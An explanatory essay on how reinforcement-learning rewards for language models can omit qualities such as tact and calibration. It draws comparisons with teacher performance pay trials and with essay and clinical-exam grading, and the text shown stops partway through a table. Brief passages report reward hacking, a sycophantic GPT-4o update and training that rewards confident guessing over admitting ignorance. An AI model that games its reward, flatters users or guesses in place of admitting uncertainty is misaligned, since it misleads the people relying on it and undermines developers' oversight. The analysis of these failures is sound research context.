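# Which values drop out of training when every criterion must be objectively checkable

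## How training scores are made and how a quality can be left out of them

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one according to those probabilities. Developers build the model in two stages. During pre-training, it learns to predict a very large body of existing text. During post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, usually by training it to imitate good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

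At this last stage, developers can shape the model only through the score. Some qualities are easy to score. For example, a program can compare a number with the known solution of an equation. Honesty about uncertainty, tact towards a distressed person and advice that still looks good a year later are much harder to score. Developers have good reasons to prefer criteria that anyone could check, but the more strictly they apply that preference, the more of these harder qualities they risk leaving out. Whether a quality left out of the score gets worse, stays the same or improves anyway depends largely on how training turns scores into changes in the model.

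### From a score to a change in the model

Most systems that train on checkable answers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025). "Policy" is the field's word for the model in training. The method comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ answers, and each answer gets a score $r_i$. The algorithm then works out how far each answer lies above or below the group's average, a quantity called its advantage:

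$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

The update raises the probability of the tokens in that answer if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Practical versions also cap the size of each update, and many penalise drift from a reference copy of the model.

The original formula also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue for dropping that step because it gives extra weight to questions that nearly all answers get right or nearly all get wrong. The division changes the size of the push but not its direction, so the simpler formula is enough for what follows.

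Because of the subtraction, a good answer is reinforced only if it scores above the average for answers to the same prompt. In the standard version of GRPO, every token of an answer receives the same advantage, since the algorithm has no information about which sentence earned the points. (*DeepSeekMath* also tests a variant that scores each reasoning step.) So traits that nobody scored, such as a turn of phrase or a tone of voice, become more or less likely along with the answer that contains them.

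### Where the scores come from

The simplest source of a training score is a program. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published post-training recipe, replaced the usual learned scoring model with a verification function and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For a math problem, the policy must put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a program can compare it with the known solution. For a coding problem, the program runs the submitted code against test cases. The component that decides whether an answer passes is called the verifier. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reward was based only on checks of correctness and format. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 math competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

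For questions without a known answer, developers have long relied on a preference model. People, or another language model, compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and the preference model learns from these choices to give any answer a single score. When people make the choices, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The score is a judgement of the whole answer, without a list of criteria. It can in principle reflect tact, or anything else that the people or models comparing the answers noticed, but it can also reflect things that nobody wanted. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rubrics as Rewards* that preference models tend to respond to answer length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model for DeepSeek-R1 on 66,000 pairs and took care that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths, but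 still used preference scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. The developers found that more steps could lead to reward hacking, in which the model being trained raises its score while moving away from what the designers meant the score to measure.

A rubric, which sits between the two, is a list of weighted criteria written for a task or a single prompt. A judging model decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is roughly the share of the available weight that the answer earned. Gunjal and colleagues point out that RLVR is the special case in which the rubric has one criterion. A single rubric can also combine sources of scores. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a program to check some criteria and a judging model to check the "fuzzy" ones.

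Rubrics have quickly come into large-scale use. For the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek kept simple rule-based checks and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, it replaced single-number preference models with rubric-guided data and used the policy itself as the judge.

### Why developers want checkable criteria

A criterion is objectively checkable if it is a yes-or-no statement about an answer and most competent graders would agree on whether it is true. They would agree on whether an answer "states that the biopsy uses a thin needle," but not reliably on whether it "is kind." Because the definition depends on agreement between graders, either a judging model or a program can apply such a criterion.

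The most obvious reason for wanting objectively checkable criteria is cost. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question. That is more than five million answers, too many for any panel of experts to read. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* credits RLVR with removing both the expense of collecting human preferences and their subjectivity.

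A judge's consistency matters more in training than in ordinary grading. Yu and colleagues observe that when a judge scores a fixed set of answers, its mistakes only add noise to the result. During training, the model keeps adapting to the judge, so any systematic mistake becomes an incentive.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably eager to please, to the point of validating users' doubts and fuelling their anger. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A program that compares two numbers gives no reward for flattery, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) accordingly calls rule-based checking "resistant to manipulation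 or exploitation". It isn't immune, however. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about RLVR, mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

Developers can also audit a list of criteria in ways they cannot audit a single number. Shan and Shao (2026) give this as a main motivation for rubrics in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, since a reader can see why one answer beat another. The judge's instructions in *MetaRubric* (2026) go further and require specific evidence for every verdict. They also require "substantive correctness, not tone", which is a sensible guard against charm but means that good tone adds nothing to the score unless a criterion covers it.

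None of this determines what the criteria should be. Even for mathematics and code, where outcomes are easiest to check, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that being able to verify an outcome does not by itself determine what to reward or by how much.

### Four kinds of difficulty

Qualities resist checking for different reasons, and a remedy for one reason may do nothing for another.

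A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, which can only be measured across many answers. A model that says it is 80% sure and turns out to be wrong may still be perfectly calibrated, since claims made with 80% confidence should be wrong one time in five. A formula can reward calibration on average over thousands of answers, but no yes-or-no criterion applied to a single answer can show whether a model is calibrated.

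Consequences are hard to score because the score is produced seconds after the answer, whereas the effect of medical or financial advice may take months to appear. Old records can partly solve this problem if they include the outcome. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), a project on hospital decisions, the model that writes the rubric has access to what later happened to the patient, although its criteria may refer only to what was known at the time.

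A checklist cannot capture tact, even though tact is fully present in the answer when it is scored. The same sentence can comfort one reader and sound patronising to another, so a grader has to weigh the wording against the person and the situation. Much of good writing is hard to check in the same way, and Kyars, in *What is RLVR?*, calls writing "extremely unverifiable".

Finally, some claims can be refuted but not confirmed. One failed test proves that a program has a bug, but a thousand passed tests don't prove that it has none. The same is true of claims like "there is no security hole in this code" and "no study contradicts this." When a verifier passes such a claim, the pass means only that the verifier found no counterexample.

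A single sentence can raise all four difficulties. When a doctor tells a patient "you have nothing to worry about", the doctor's confidence may not match their record of being right, the outcome is not yet known, the tone may soothe or dismiss the patient, and the claim that nothing is wrong can be disproved but hardly proved.

### Omission, substitution and outweighing

A quality can fail to reach the policy even when everyone involved values it. The simplest way this happens is that no criterion covers the quality. Gunjal and colleagues tried using the same generic criteria, such as conciseness and correct information, for every prompt. This did worse than rubrics written for each prompt because, they explain, the generic criteria missed what particular prompts required.

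Under substitution, designers replace the quality with a checkable stand-in. For example, *GIM* (2026), a test of language models, advises rubric writers to use the criterion "Uses a bullet-point list" instead of "clearly formatted to be easy to read." Graders will agree on whether a response has bullet points, but it can be hard to read with them or easy to read without them. Even a crude stand-in can still improve the quality it replaces. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language. They report that this made the text more readable but performance slightly worse.

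A quality is outweighed when it has a criterion but conflicting criteria carry more reward. This is sometimes deliberate. Gunjal and colleagues hold that factual correctness "must outweigh" stylistic clarity, and in one version of their method an essential criterion counts 1.0 and an optional one 0.3. In the GPT-4o episode it was accidental, and the signals that carried more reward included users' approval, so checkable criteria aren't the only cause.

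A quality that training doesn't check may stay where it was while other abilities improve (neglect), or training may make it worse (erosion). Telling the two apart requires measuring the quality before training as well as after. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero had limited ability in writing and attributes this to training focused narrowly on reasoning. Neglect would be enough to explain this, since the paper describes a low level rather than a decline. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) alleges erosion. It lists reduced abstention (the model declines less often to answer when it lacks the knowledge) and miscalibration among the side effects of RLVR, and calls them a tax on the gains.

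### Four replies to a frightened patient

Training can erode a quality without anyone asking for it. In an invented example, a patient writes that a scan found a lump in their thyroid and that they are terrified. The rubric has five criteria worth 0.2 each: the reply should say that most such lumps are harmless, name the next test, say how long results take, list the symptoms that call for urgent care, and suggest questions for the specialist. All five are objectively checkable, and none concerns tone.

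The policy writes four replies. Two are blunt and meet every criterion but the last. The other two begin with the patient's fear and explain the situation gently, but they are shorter and leave out the urgent symptoms as well.

| Reply | Manner | Score | Group average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blunt | 0.8 | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| B | Blunt | 0.8 | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| C | Gentle | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
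| D | Gentle | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 |

The update makes every token of A and B more likely, including the curt phrases. It makes every token of C and D less likely, including the sentences that acknowledged the patient's fear, even though C and D lost their points because of the missing symptoms.

Suppose that the policy has only these two manners, and that each round of training multiplies the probability of a reply by one plus its advantage. Real updates are messier and usually much smaller. Gentle replies start at 50% of the total and fall to 45% after one round, about 40% after two and about 11% after ten. The change in their share each round equals the covariance between gentleness and the score, which is −0.05 in the first round. An unscored trait therefore declines when it tends to accompany low scores and rises when it tends to accompany high ones. Gentleness declines here because the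 gentle replies in this group are also brief. A more capable policy might break that link by often writing replies that are both gentle and complete, and then the covariance would shrink towards zero and gentleness would survive.

Adding a criterion for tact may not be enough to make training favour tact. If the criterion is worth 0.1 points, the gentle replies score 0.7 and still lose to the blunt ones, which score 0.8, so tact is outweighed. If it is worth 0.3, the gentle replies score 0.9 and win. But to make graders agree, the designers might word the criterion as "contains a sentence acknowledging the patient's fear". A blunt reply can then open with "I understand that this is worrying", stay otherwise unchanged and score 1.1. Training now favours the stock sentence, which the designers have substituted for tact.

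If all four replies, blunt and gentle alike, meet the same four of the original five criteria, each scores 0.8, the average is 0.8, and every advantage is zero. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) describes the same situation in groups where every answer is correct, which yield no useful relative advantage because their scores do not vary. This prompt pushes the policy neither towards tact nor away from it, so tact is neglected. Training on other prompts may still shift the policy's manner, because the same parameters produce every reply.

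## Teachers paid by test scores and teachers paid on a manager's judgement

Employers face a similar problem when they can measure only part of a job. In schools, for example, exams measure some of what pupils gain from a teacher but miss much of the rest. Economists have a theory of what should happen when teachers' pay depends on exam results, and they have tested it in randomised trials that assign pay schemes to schools by lottery.

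### A worker with two tasks

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) wanted to explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage even when the employer can measure output well. In their model, an employer hires a worker who divides effort among several tasks. The employer cannot see the effort, only noisy signals of it, and some tasks give no usable signal. Pay consists of a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to the signals. The worker dislikes risk and finds each further unit of effort harder than the last. In the main version of the model, all the tasks draw on the same attention, so working harder on one makes it harder to work on the others.

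Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people don't dislike all work. Up to a point, a worker is content to work for a fixed wage alone and will divide the time as the employer asks. Most earlier models lacked this assumption. Without it, workers on a fixed wage would make no effort, and a fixed wage could hardly be the best contract in the model.

A small invented example shows the mechanism. A teacher prepares lessons for ten hours a week, five on exam skills, which a test measures, and five on pupils' curiosity, which it doesn't. Let $x$ be the hours the teacher adds to exam skills and $y$ the hours added to curiosity, with a negative number meaning a cut. Changing the routine costs the teacher $\tfrac{1}{2}(x^2+y^2+xy)$, where the $xy$ term makes the two tasks compete. If the school pays a bonus $b$ for each extra hour on exam skills, the teacher maximises

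$$bx-\tfrac{1}{2}(x^2+y^2+xy)$$

which gives $x=\tfrac{4}{3}b$ and $y=-\tfrac{2}{3}b$. For every two hours that the bonus adds to exam skills, it takes one away from curiosity.

Whether the bonus is worth paying depends on what the hours are worth. Suppose an hour on exam skills is worth 3. The surplus in the table is the value of the week's work minus the teacher's cost. The bonus cancels out because the teacher gains what the school pays.

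| Bonus per hour | Hours on exam skills | Hours on curiosity | Surplus if an hour on curiosity is worth 3 | Surplus if it is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 30 | 45 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 4 | 31.5 | 43.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 30 | 39 |

A school that cared only about exam skills should pay the full 3. If curiosity is worth as much as exam skills, the full bonus achieves nothing overall, and the best bonus is half as large. If curiosity is worth twice as much, the best bonus is zero. The example leaves out noise and risk, and if the test is noisy and the teacher dislikes risk, any positive bonus should be smaller still.

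Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a starker result for a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with no care at all is worth nothing. If the builder's hours are fully interchangeable between the two, any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads the builder to put all the effort into punctuality. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. Where the employer can separate the tasks, another remedy is to give the easily measured ones to one worker and the rest to another.

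All of this assumes that the tasks compete. If work on one makes the other easier, the $xy$ term changes sign, and a bonus for exam skills raises the hours spent on curiosity too. Under this theory, then, paying teachers by test scores may or may not do harm, depending on how the tasks interact and how much teachers already do without a bonus.

### Two ways of ranking the same teachers

*Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Employee Productivity* (Andrabi and Brown, 2025) reports an 18-month trial in 234 schools belonging to a large private school system in Pakistan. In the control schools, every teacher got a 5% raise. In the other schools, raises ranged from 0 to 10% depending on the teacher's rank within the school. Some of these schools ranked teachers by their pupils' progress on tests, compared with pupils elsewhere who had started at the same level. The others ranked them by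 a rating from a manager, who was a principal or vice-principal. All three contracts cost the school system the same, and the two incentive schemes used the same bands of raises, so the two schemes differed only in how they ranked teachers.

Test-based pay raised test scores by 0.092 standard deviations and manager-rated pay raised them by 0.086, a difference well within chance. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Pupils also did better on questions from international exams and on material from the previous school year. Neither had appeared in the school system's own standardised exams, so the gains weren't just memorised answers.

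There is only thin evidence that test-based pay worsened pupils' attitudes compared with a flat raise. The researchers surveyed pupils on love of learning, ethical behaviour, global citizenship, inquisitiveness and dislike of school, and combined the answers into one index. Test-based pay lowered the index by 0.033 standard deviations relative to the flat raise, but a gap that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.29). Manager-rated pay raised it by 0.017, which is also statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only the gap between the two incentive schemes, about 0.05, is significant even at the lenient 10% level. The strongest single result is that dislike of school was clearly higher under test-based pay than under manager-rated pay.

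The evidence on teaching is firmer. The research team filmed 6,800 hours of lessons. In an average 20-minute observation, test preparation took up 0.14 minutes in the control schools and about 0.75 minutes under test-based pay. That is roughly a fivefold increase, but still under 4% of the observed time. Lessons under test-based pay also involved pupils less, and the classroom climate was somewhat more negative. Manager-rated pay produced no detectable change in any of these measures.

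Managers rated teachers on their own judgement, but they still cared a great deal about test results. When asked to rate imaginary teachers, they gave pupils' test progress twice the weight of attendance or classroom management. At the start of the year, each manager also wrote between four and ten weighted criteria for each teacher, ranging from pupils' spoken English to help with an after-school event. Manager-rated pay was therefore based on something quite close to a rubric, written for each teacher and scored by someone who had watched them work.

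The criteria in that rubric seem to have mattered. Managers in all the schools wrote criteria, but pay depended on them only in the manager-rated schools, so Andrabi and Brown could compare teachers who had similar criteria with and without pay at stake. When pay was at stake, giving test results more weight raised test scores and lowered the attitude index, although the second effect is significant only at the 10% level. This suggests that a manager who rewarded only test results would have caused much the same distortion as the test-based contract.

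Noise is the other part of Andrabi and Brown's explanation. Teachers under manager-rated pay were more likely to say that hard work led to a bigger raise, and the behaviour the researchers observed predicted managers' ratings much better than it predicted the test-based rankings. Test scores depend on pupils' homes, their health and a good deal of luck. When the spread of raises is fixed, an extra hour of work does less to change a teacher's ranking if luck plays a larger part in it. Manager-rated pay may therefore have led teachers to work harder overall, which would explain how it raised test scores as much as a scheme that rewarded nothing else. Andrabi and Brown estimate that making a contract one standard deviation noisier lowers test scores by 0.17 standard deviations, but the statistical method behind that figure is shaky here because it relies on weak variation in noise. Noise and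 the choice of what to reward together account for less than half of the gap in pupils' attitudes.

A manager's judgement also has to be good enough to base pay on. Andrabi and Brown asked teachers how accurately their manager would rate their colleagues. Teachers expected the fifth of managers with the worst reputation to be off by more than two steps on a five-step scale. The researchers cannot rule out that manager-rated pay had no effect on test scores in those managers' schools. Ratings can also be biased. *Understanding Gender Discrimination by Managers* (Brown, 2026) varied how often managers observed each employee and whether the ratings affected pay. Managers rated men about 10% higher than women with similar records when the ratings affected pay, but no higher when the ratings were only feedback. The gap shrank when managers observed employees more often.

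A trial outside schools suggests that distortion is not inevitable. *Hierarchy and Performance Pay* (Genicot, Mansoor and Mansuri, 2026) studied agricultural advisers in Punjab, Pakistan, and compared bonuses tied to digital activity records with bonuses allocated by supervisors. Meetings with farmers got longer under every scheme, although the two-task model suggests that advisers on the activity-based bonus might rush meetings to fit in more of them. Length is only a rough proxy for a meeting's quality. Light oversight of the supervisors also reduced favouritism.

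### Kenyan schools that got more pupils to sit the exam

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied a scheme that offered prizes to teachers in 50 Kenyan primary schools, and compared those schools with 50 similar ones. The prizes were goods such as suits, tea sets and bed linen, worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary. They went to whole schools with the best or most improved average scores on the government's district exams.

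The scheme gave a low score to any pupil who missed the exam, to stop teachers from pushing weak pupils out. In most subjects that score was 15, while a pupil who guessed every answer could expect about 25. A school could raise its average by persuading a pupil who would have missed the exam to take it and guess. By the second year, participation in the exams was 7 percentage points higher in the prize schools, and the score that determined the prizes was 0.215 standard deviations higher. About two-thirds of that rise came from the extra participation. The dropout rate, which the rule was meant to reduce, didn't change.

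Pupils in the prize schools who took the government exams scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher. On a separate exam that carried no prizes, the effect in the second year was close to zero. That exam consisted mostly of fill-in-the-blank questions, while the government exams were multiple choice. The prize schools held more test-preparation sessions, and their pupils improved more on multiple-choice questions than on open ones, probably because they had learned not to leave blanks. Their teachers didn't turn up more often or set more homework.

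The estimates are too imprecise to rule out equal effects on the two exams. Glewwe and colleagues also found no sign that anything got worse, so their evidence suggests that the Kenyan scheme neglected broader learning without harming it.

None of these trials followed pupils into adult life, so they cannot show how much the unmeasured part of teaching matters later. Kirabo Jackson's *What Do Test Scores Miss?* (2018) comes closer, using records of ninth-grade pupils in North Carolina. Jackson estimated each teacher's effect on test scores and on behaviour, measured by absences, suspensions, course grades and repeated years. The two effects were only weakly correlated, so a teacher's effect on test scores was a poor guide to their effect on behaviour. Effects on behaviour were also the better predictor of whether pupils finished high school. Using both measures more than doubled the variation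 in teachers' long-run effects that Jackson could predict.

Absences and suspensions can be checked objectively, so records of them can capture part of what test scores miss. But these records came from schools that weren't paying teachers to improve them. A school that paid for fewer suspensions might suspend fewer pupils without any change in how anyone behaved.

### Why the unrewarded subjects improved in India

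*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports much more encouraging results from 300 rural government schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. In 100 schools, each teacher could earn a bonus for their own pupils' average improvement in maths and language. In another 100, teachers shared a bonus for the whole school's improvement. The remaining 100 offered no bonus. The average bonus was around 3% of a year's salary.

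After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. They were also ahead by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, for which teachers earned no bonus. The gains were about as large on new questions as on questions that had appeared in earlier tests. Pupils also gained on "conceptual" questions, which tested familiar knowledge in an unfamiliar form.

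Muralidharan and Sundararaman suggest that Indian teachers were doing so little to begin with that a bonus could add effort without taking it from other work, an explanation that follows directly from the two-task model. An earlier national survey had found a quarter of teachers absent on any given day and fewer than half teaching. The researchers also suspect that, because exams dominate schooling in India, preparing pupils for a test there is not very different from teaching them well.

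Slack cannot be the whole story, though, because Kenya had plenty of it too. About 20% of the teachers in the Kenyan comparison schools were absent on a typical day, and the prizes didn't change that. (The Indian bonuses didn't improve attendance either. Teachers there taught more, and more effectively, when they were present.)

The researchers also worked out how much better each pupil did in maths and language than the pupil's earlier scores and background would predict. After they accounted for this progress, being in a bonus school made almost no further difference to science or social studies, the unrewarded subjects. Apparently teachers did nothing extra for those subjects, and pupils improved in them because they had become better at reading and arithmetic, since a child who reads better will do better on a social studies exam.

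The design of the incentives probably mattered as well. Indian teachers earned money for every percentage point of average improvement (above a threshold in the first year), outside teams ran the tests, and the questions mixed textbook exercises with unfamiliar ones. Teachers had no easy way to raise results comparable to getting more pupils to sit the exam. After two years, individual bonuses had raised average scores in maths and language by 0.28 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for shared bonuses. Glewwe and colleagues, comparing the two countries, suggest that small shared prizes may encourage actions that take little effort, while stronger individual incentives could encourage real teaching. They also raise the possibility that Indian pupils had merely become better at taking tests, but this seems unlikely to explain much, since Muralidharan and Sundararaman found similar gains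 on multiple-choice and open questions.

The trials also differ in which unrewarded outcomes they measured. The Indian trial covered other school subjects, which depend on the same skills as the rewarded ones. The Pakistani trial also measured whether pupils enjoyed learning and liked their school, and the less favourable signs appeared there, even though the academic gains were as broad as in India. Both results make sense if rewarding a skill improves whatever depends on that skill but does not protect other outcomes. The Indian trial cannot confirm this, because it didn't measure pupils' enjoyment of school.

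### What competes with what inside a model

Holmstrom and Milgrom's proofs don't apply directly to a language model, because it doesn't get tired, earn a wage, dislike risk or decide how to divide its effort. A checked quality can rise at the expense of an unchecked one only if something other than effort makes them compete.

Answer length is the simplest candidate for a limit that works like the teacher's ten hours. If training limits a reply to 200 words, words used to reassure a patient cannot be used to list symptoms. If the limit is generous, the reply has room for both.

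Shared parameters can link qualities that never appear in the same answer. An update that makes maths solutions terser may make condolences terser too. Such links can also help, much as better reading helped Indian pupils in social studies. Neither the economic theory nor the training formula predicts whether a link will help or harm.

The penalty for drifting from the reference copy of the model is the nearest thing to the cost of effort that the teacher in the worked example incurred by departing from the usual week. The five hours that the teacher spent on curiosity when there was no bonus correspond to the manners that the model already had before reinforcement learning. A heavier penalty helps to preserve those manners, but it also slows progress on whatever the score rewards, as a smaller bonus would.

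Noise can weaken incentives in training too. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, it matters mainly because workers dislike risk, which has no equivalent in training, but Andrabi and Brown's explanation requires only a fixed spread of rewards. The original version of GRPO fixes the spread by dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose a verifier makes random errors, unrelated to the quality of the answers, with three times the variance of the real differences in quality. The errors double the standard deviation of the scores, which halves the average push towards better answers. Without the division, they would leave the average push unchanged and only make each update less reliable.

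In other respects, the comparison with teachers probably understates the danger. A manager in Pakistan rated each teacher once a year, whereas a judging model may score millions of answers while the model being trained keeps adapting to the judge's biases. In Kenya, the gain on the prize formula had vanished by the year after the prizes stopped, but a change made in training stays in the model's parameters after the scoring ends. A quality that training has eroded therefore won't come back unless later training restores it.

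Splitting the job is often impossible too. A school can hire one teacher to drill arithmetic and another to lead discussions, but a model answering a frightened patient has to be both accurate and tactful in the same reply.

Some qualities conflict so directly that neither more words nor a looser drift penalty would help. When a model can't reliably answer a question, it can guess or answer "I don't know". If a right answer earns a point while a wrong answer and an honest "I don't know" both earn nothing, guessing has the higher average score, however small the chance of being right. Similarly, any bonus for punctuality in the builder's contract, however small, drew all the effort away from care.

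## What survives when graders must agree: essays, clinical exams and AI rubrics

Qualities can drop out of a score before training starts, because someone must first decide what the score will count, and requiring graders to agree narrows the choice. Universities and medical schools faced this problem decades before AI developers did. Their examiners have sometimes marked the same performance twice, once against a checklist and once with a broader judgement, which can show where the two methods give different results.

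### Sadler's argument against fixed criteria

University teachers used to give most essays a single overall grade. Since the mid-1990s, many have switched to analytic grading, in which the teacher publishes a list of criteria with the assignment, judges the work on each one and combines the results, usually by a formula. Some institutions have made this compulsory. Sadler (2009) argues in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* that this method would give many works the wrong grade even if teachers applied it without mistakes.

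Sadler's argument concerns work with no single correct answer, such as essays, design projects and consultations with patients. Sadler starts from the premise that explaining the quality of such work takes several criteria, some of which may be abstract. Experts must judge quality directly, because no set procedure would lead a non-expert to the right grade. Sadler also assumes, for the sake of argument, that each piece of work has a "true" grade, which analytic grading and overall judgement are both meant to approximate. If the two methods were equivalent, a careful marker would get nearly the same grade from both.

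Sadler reports six ways practice departs from this picture. Many markers form an overall impression first and then distribute points across the criteria to fit it. Some brilliant essays are not outstanding on every criterion, while some mediocre ones do well on all of them, and some markers quietly adjust the criterion scores until the total matches the grade they believe in. Sometimes a marker knows exactly what made an essay special but cannot count it, because publishing the criteria commits markers to using no others. Criteria that look distinct on paper overlap in use. Teachers who set the same kind of essay use different criteria. Two markers often agree on a grade but disagree about the criteria that supposedly produced it.

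Part of the explanation is that any list includes only a sample of the possible criteria. Published lists for essays usually have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler once collected more than 50 from such lists and could have found more. Other qualities are never listed because nobody has found words for them, and markers learn to recognise them only through experience.

Adding up the scores also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, so an essay that ignores the question can still earn points for its polish. It also ignores how criteria combine. Six criteria can form 15 pairs and 42 larger combinations, and a good marker may respond to some of these. For example, a daring thesis is worth more when the evidence is solid. Sadler doubts that a longer list of criteria would help, because the more pieces a marker breaks the work into, the harder it is to represent how they fit together.

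Sadler proposes a demanding test for any list of criteria. The list is sufficient if nobody can find or invent either an outstanding work that fails to excel on at least one criterion or a work that is strong on every criterion but still not good.

The evidence here is fairly weak. The six anomalies come from conversations with academics, and Sadler does not estimate how common they are. There is also no independent way to find an essay's true grade, so when the total and the overall judgement differ, we need a further argument to show that the total is wrong. Sadler argues that an overall judgement can take in everything on a list of criteria and more. That means it could be more accurate than the total, but it doesn't show that markers usually get it right. Sadler describes the record of traditional overall marking as poor and does not go so far as to recommend a return to it. Markers are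 harsher on an average essay after a run of excellent ones, let what they know of a student's diligence affect the grade, drift towards leniency or severity over a long session, and may be biased by race or gender.

Sadler also exempts a class of tasks that is important for AI. Suppose students must devise a strategy for solving a type of technical problem, and the teacher measures whether it works, how long it takes and how it copes with difficult cases. If nothing else about the strategy matters, those three criteria define its quality completely. Much of the mathematics and code used in RLVR is close to this. The exemption no longer applies when people also want something else, such as code that a colleague can read.

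### Agreement and accuracy

Testing specialists distinguish between a score's reliability and its validity. A score is reliable to the extent that it would stay the same under different conditions, such as with another marker. It is valid to the extent that it supports the conclusions people draw from it. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is reliable, but it is not a valid measure of weight.

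In a 1989 handbook chapter on validity, the psychologist Samuel Messick named two main ways a test can fall short of measuring the intended quality, called the construct. In construct under-representation, the test is too narrow and misses an important part of the construct. In construct-irrelevant variance, something else affects the scores, such as handwriting in a history exam. Leaving out a criterion for tact is a clear case of under-representation. Replacing a quality with a checkable substitute usually causes both problems, as when a rubric uses bullet points to measure readability.

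An invented calculation shows how requiring graders to agree can make a score less valid. Suppose a reply's quality is the sum of its accuracy and its tact, which vary equally and independently across replies. Graders judge accuracy perfectly, but each makes a random error in judging tact, and that error varies as much as tact itself.

| What the graders score | Correlation between two such scores | Correlation with true quality |
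|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy and tact, one grader | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy and tact, average of four graders | 0.89 | 0.94 |

A designer who looks only at agreement will drop tact and end up with the worst score of the three. But if the error in judging tact varies more than twice as much as tact itself, a single grader's score tracks quality better without tact. Averaging helps only if the graders err independently. If four graders all mistake length for care, they will agree with each other, but averaging their scores won't remove the error.

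### Checklists and overall ratings in clinical exams

Medical schools have compared the two methods more systematically than essay markers have. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), students move through timed stations and perform a task at each, such as questioning a person trained to play a patient, while an examiner scores them. With a checklist, the examiner records whether the student did each specific thing on a list. With a global rating, the examiner judges broader aspects of the performance, such as communication or efficiency, on a multi-point scale.

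*A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* (Mahmoud, 2023) describes a study that Brian Hodges and colleagues published in 1999. Experienced family doctors scored significantly lower on checklists than residents (doctors still in specialist training) and medical students did, but significantly higher on global ratings. The usual explanation is that experts focus on the likely diagnosis and skip questions they don't need, so they lose points on a checklist that gives one for each question asked.

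Part of the explanation for this finding may be that experienced doctors skip things that matter, and that examiners who are experienced doctors themselves give high marks to a manner they recognise. The result shows that the two methods measured different things, but not which method patients should prefer.

Later studies of students find much closer agreement. Mahmoud compared a checklist with a broader rating for 71 final-year medical students in Riyadh, each tested at three stations. The checklist was worth 30 points, and the broader rating, worth 20, covered clinical competence, communication, knowledge and empathy. The two totals correlated at 0.858. This is limited evidence against Hodges and colleagues, because all the students were at the same stage, so their scores could not show experts falling behind beginners. The same examiner also filled in both forms. Mahmoud asked examiners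 to enter the broader ratings before adding up the checklist, but they had already used the checklist while watching the student.

The agreement also varies widely between stations. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* (Khan and Khan, 2025) examined 20 stations taken by 93 fourth-year students in Medina. The share of variation in one score that the other accounted for ranged from 35% to 87% across stations. (Mahmoud's correlation corresponds to roughly 74%.) The lowest figure came from a physical examination station where students averaged 98%, which left little variation to explain. Two stations on managing a patient's treatment in the second exam had figures of 74% and 87%. Stations on taking a patient's history ranged from 40% to 85%, so even the type of task is a poor guide to whether a checklist will match an examiner's judgement.

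*The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine* (Read, Bell and colleagues, 2015) challenges the assumption that checklists at least make graders more consistent. The researchers filmed 12 veterinary students haltering a cow, bandaging a horse, suturing skin, and putting on a surgical gown and gloves. Twelve raters scored every video, first with a checklist and then with a global scale that described the low, middle and high points of each dimension. The researchers calculated how consistently the scores separated stronger from weaker students, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

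| Raters | Checklist | Global scale |
|---|---|---|
| New to this kind of exam | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Experienced | 0.76 | 0.86 |

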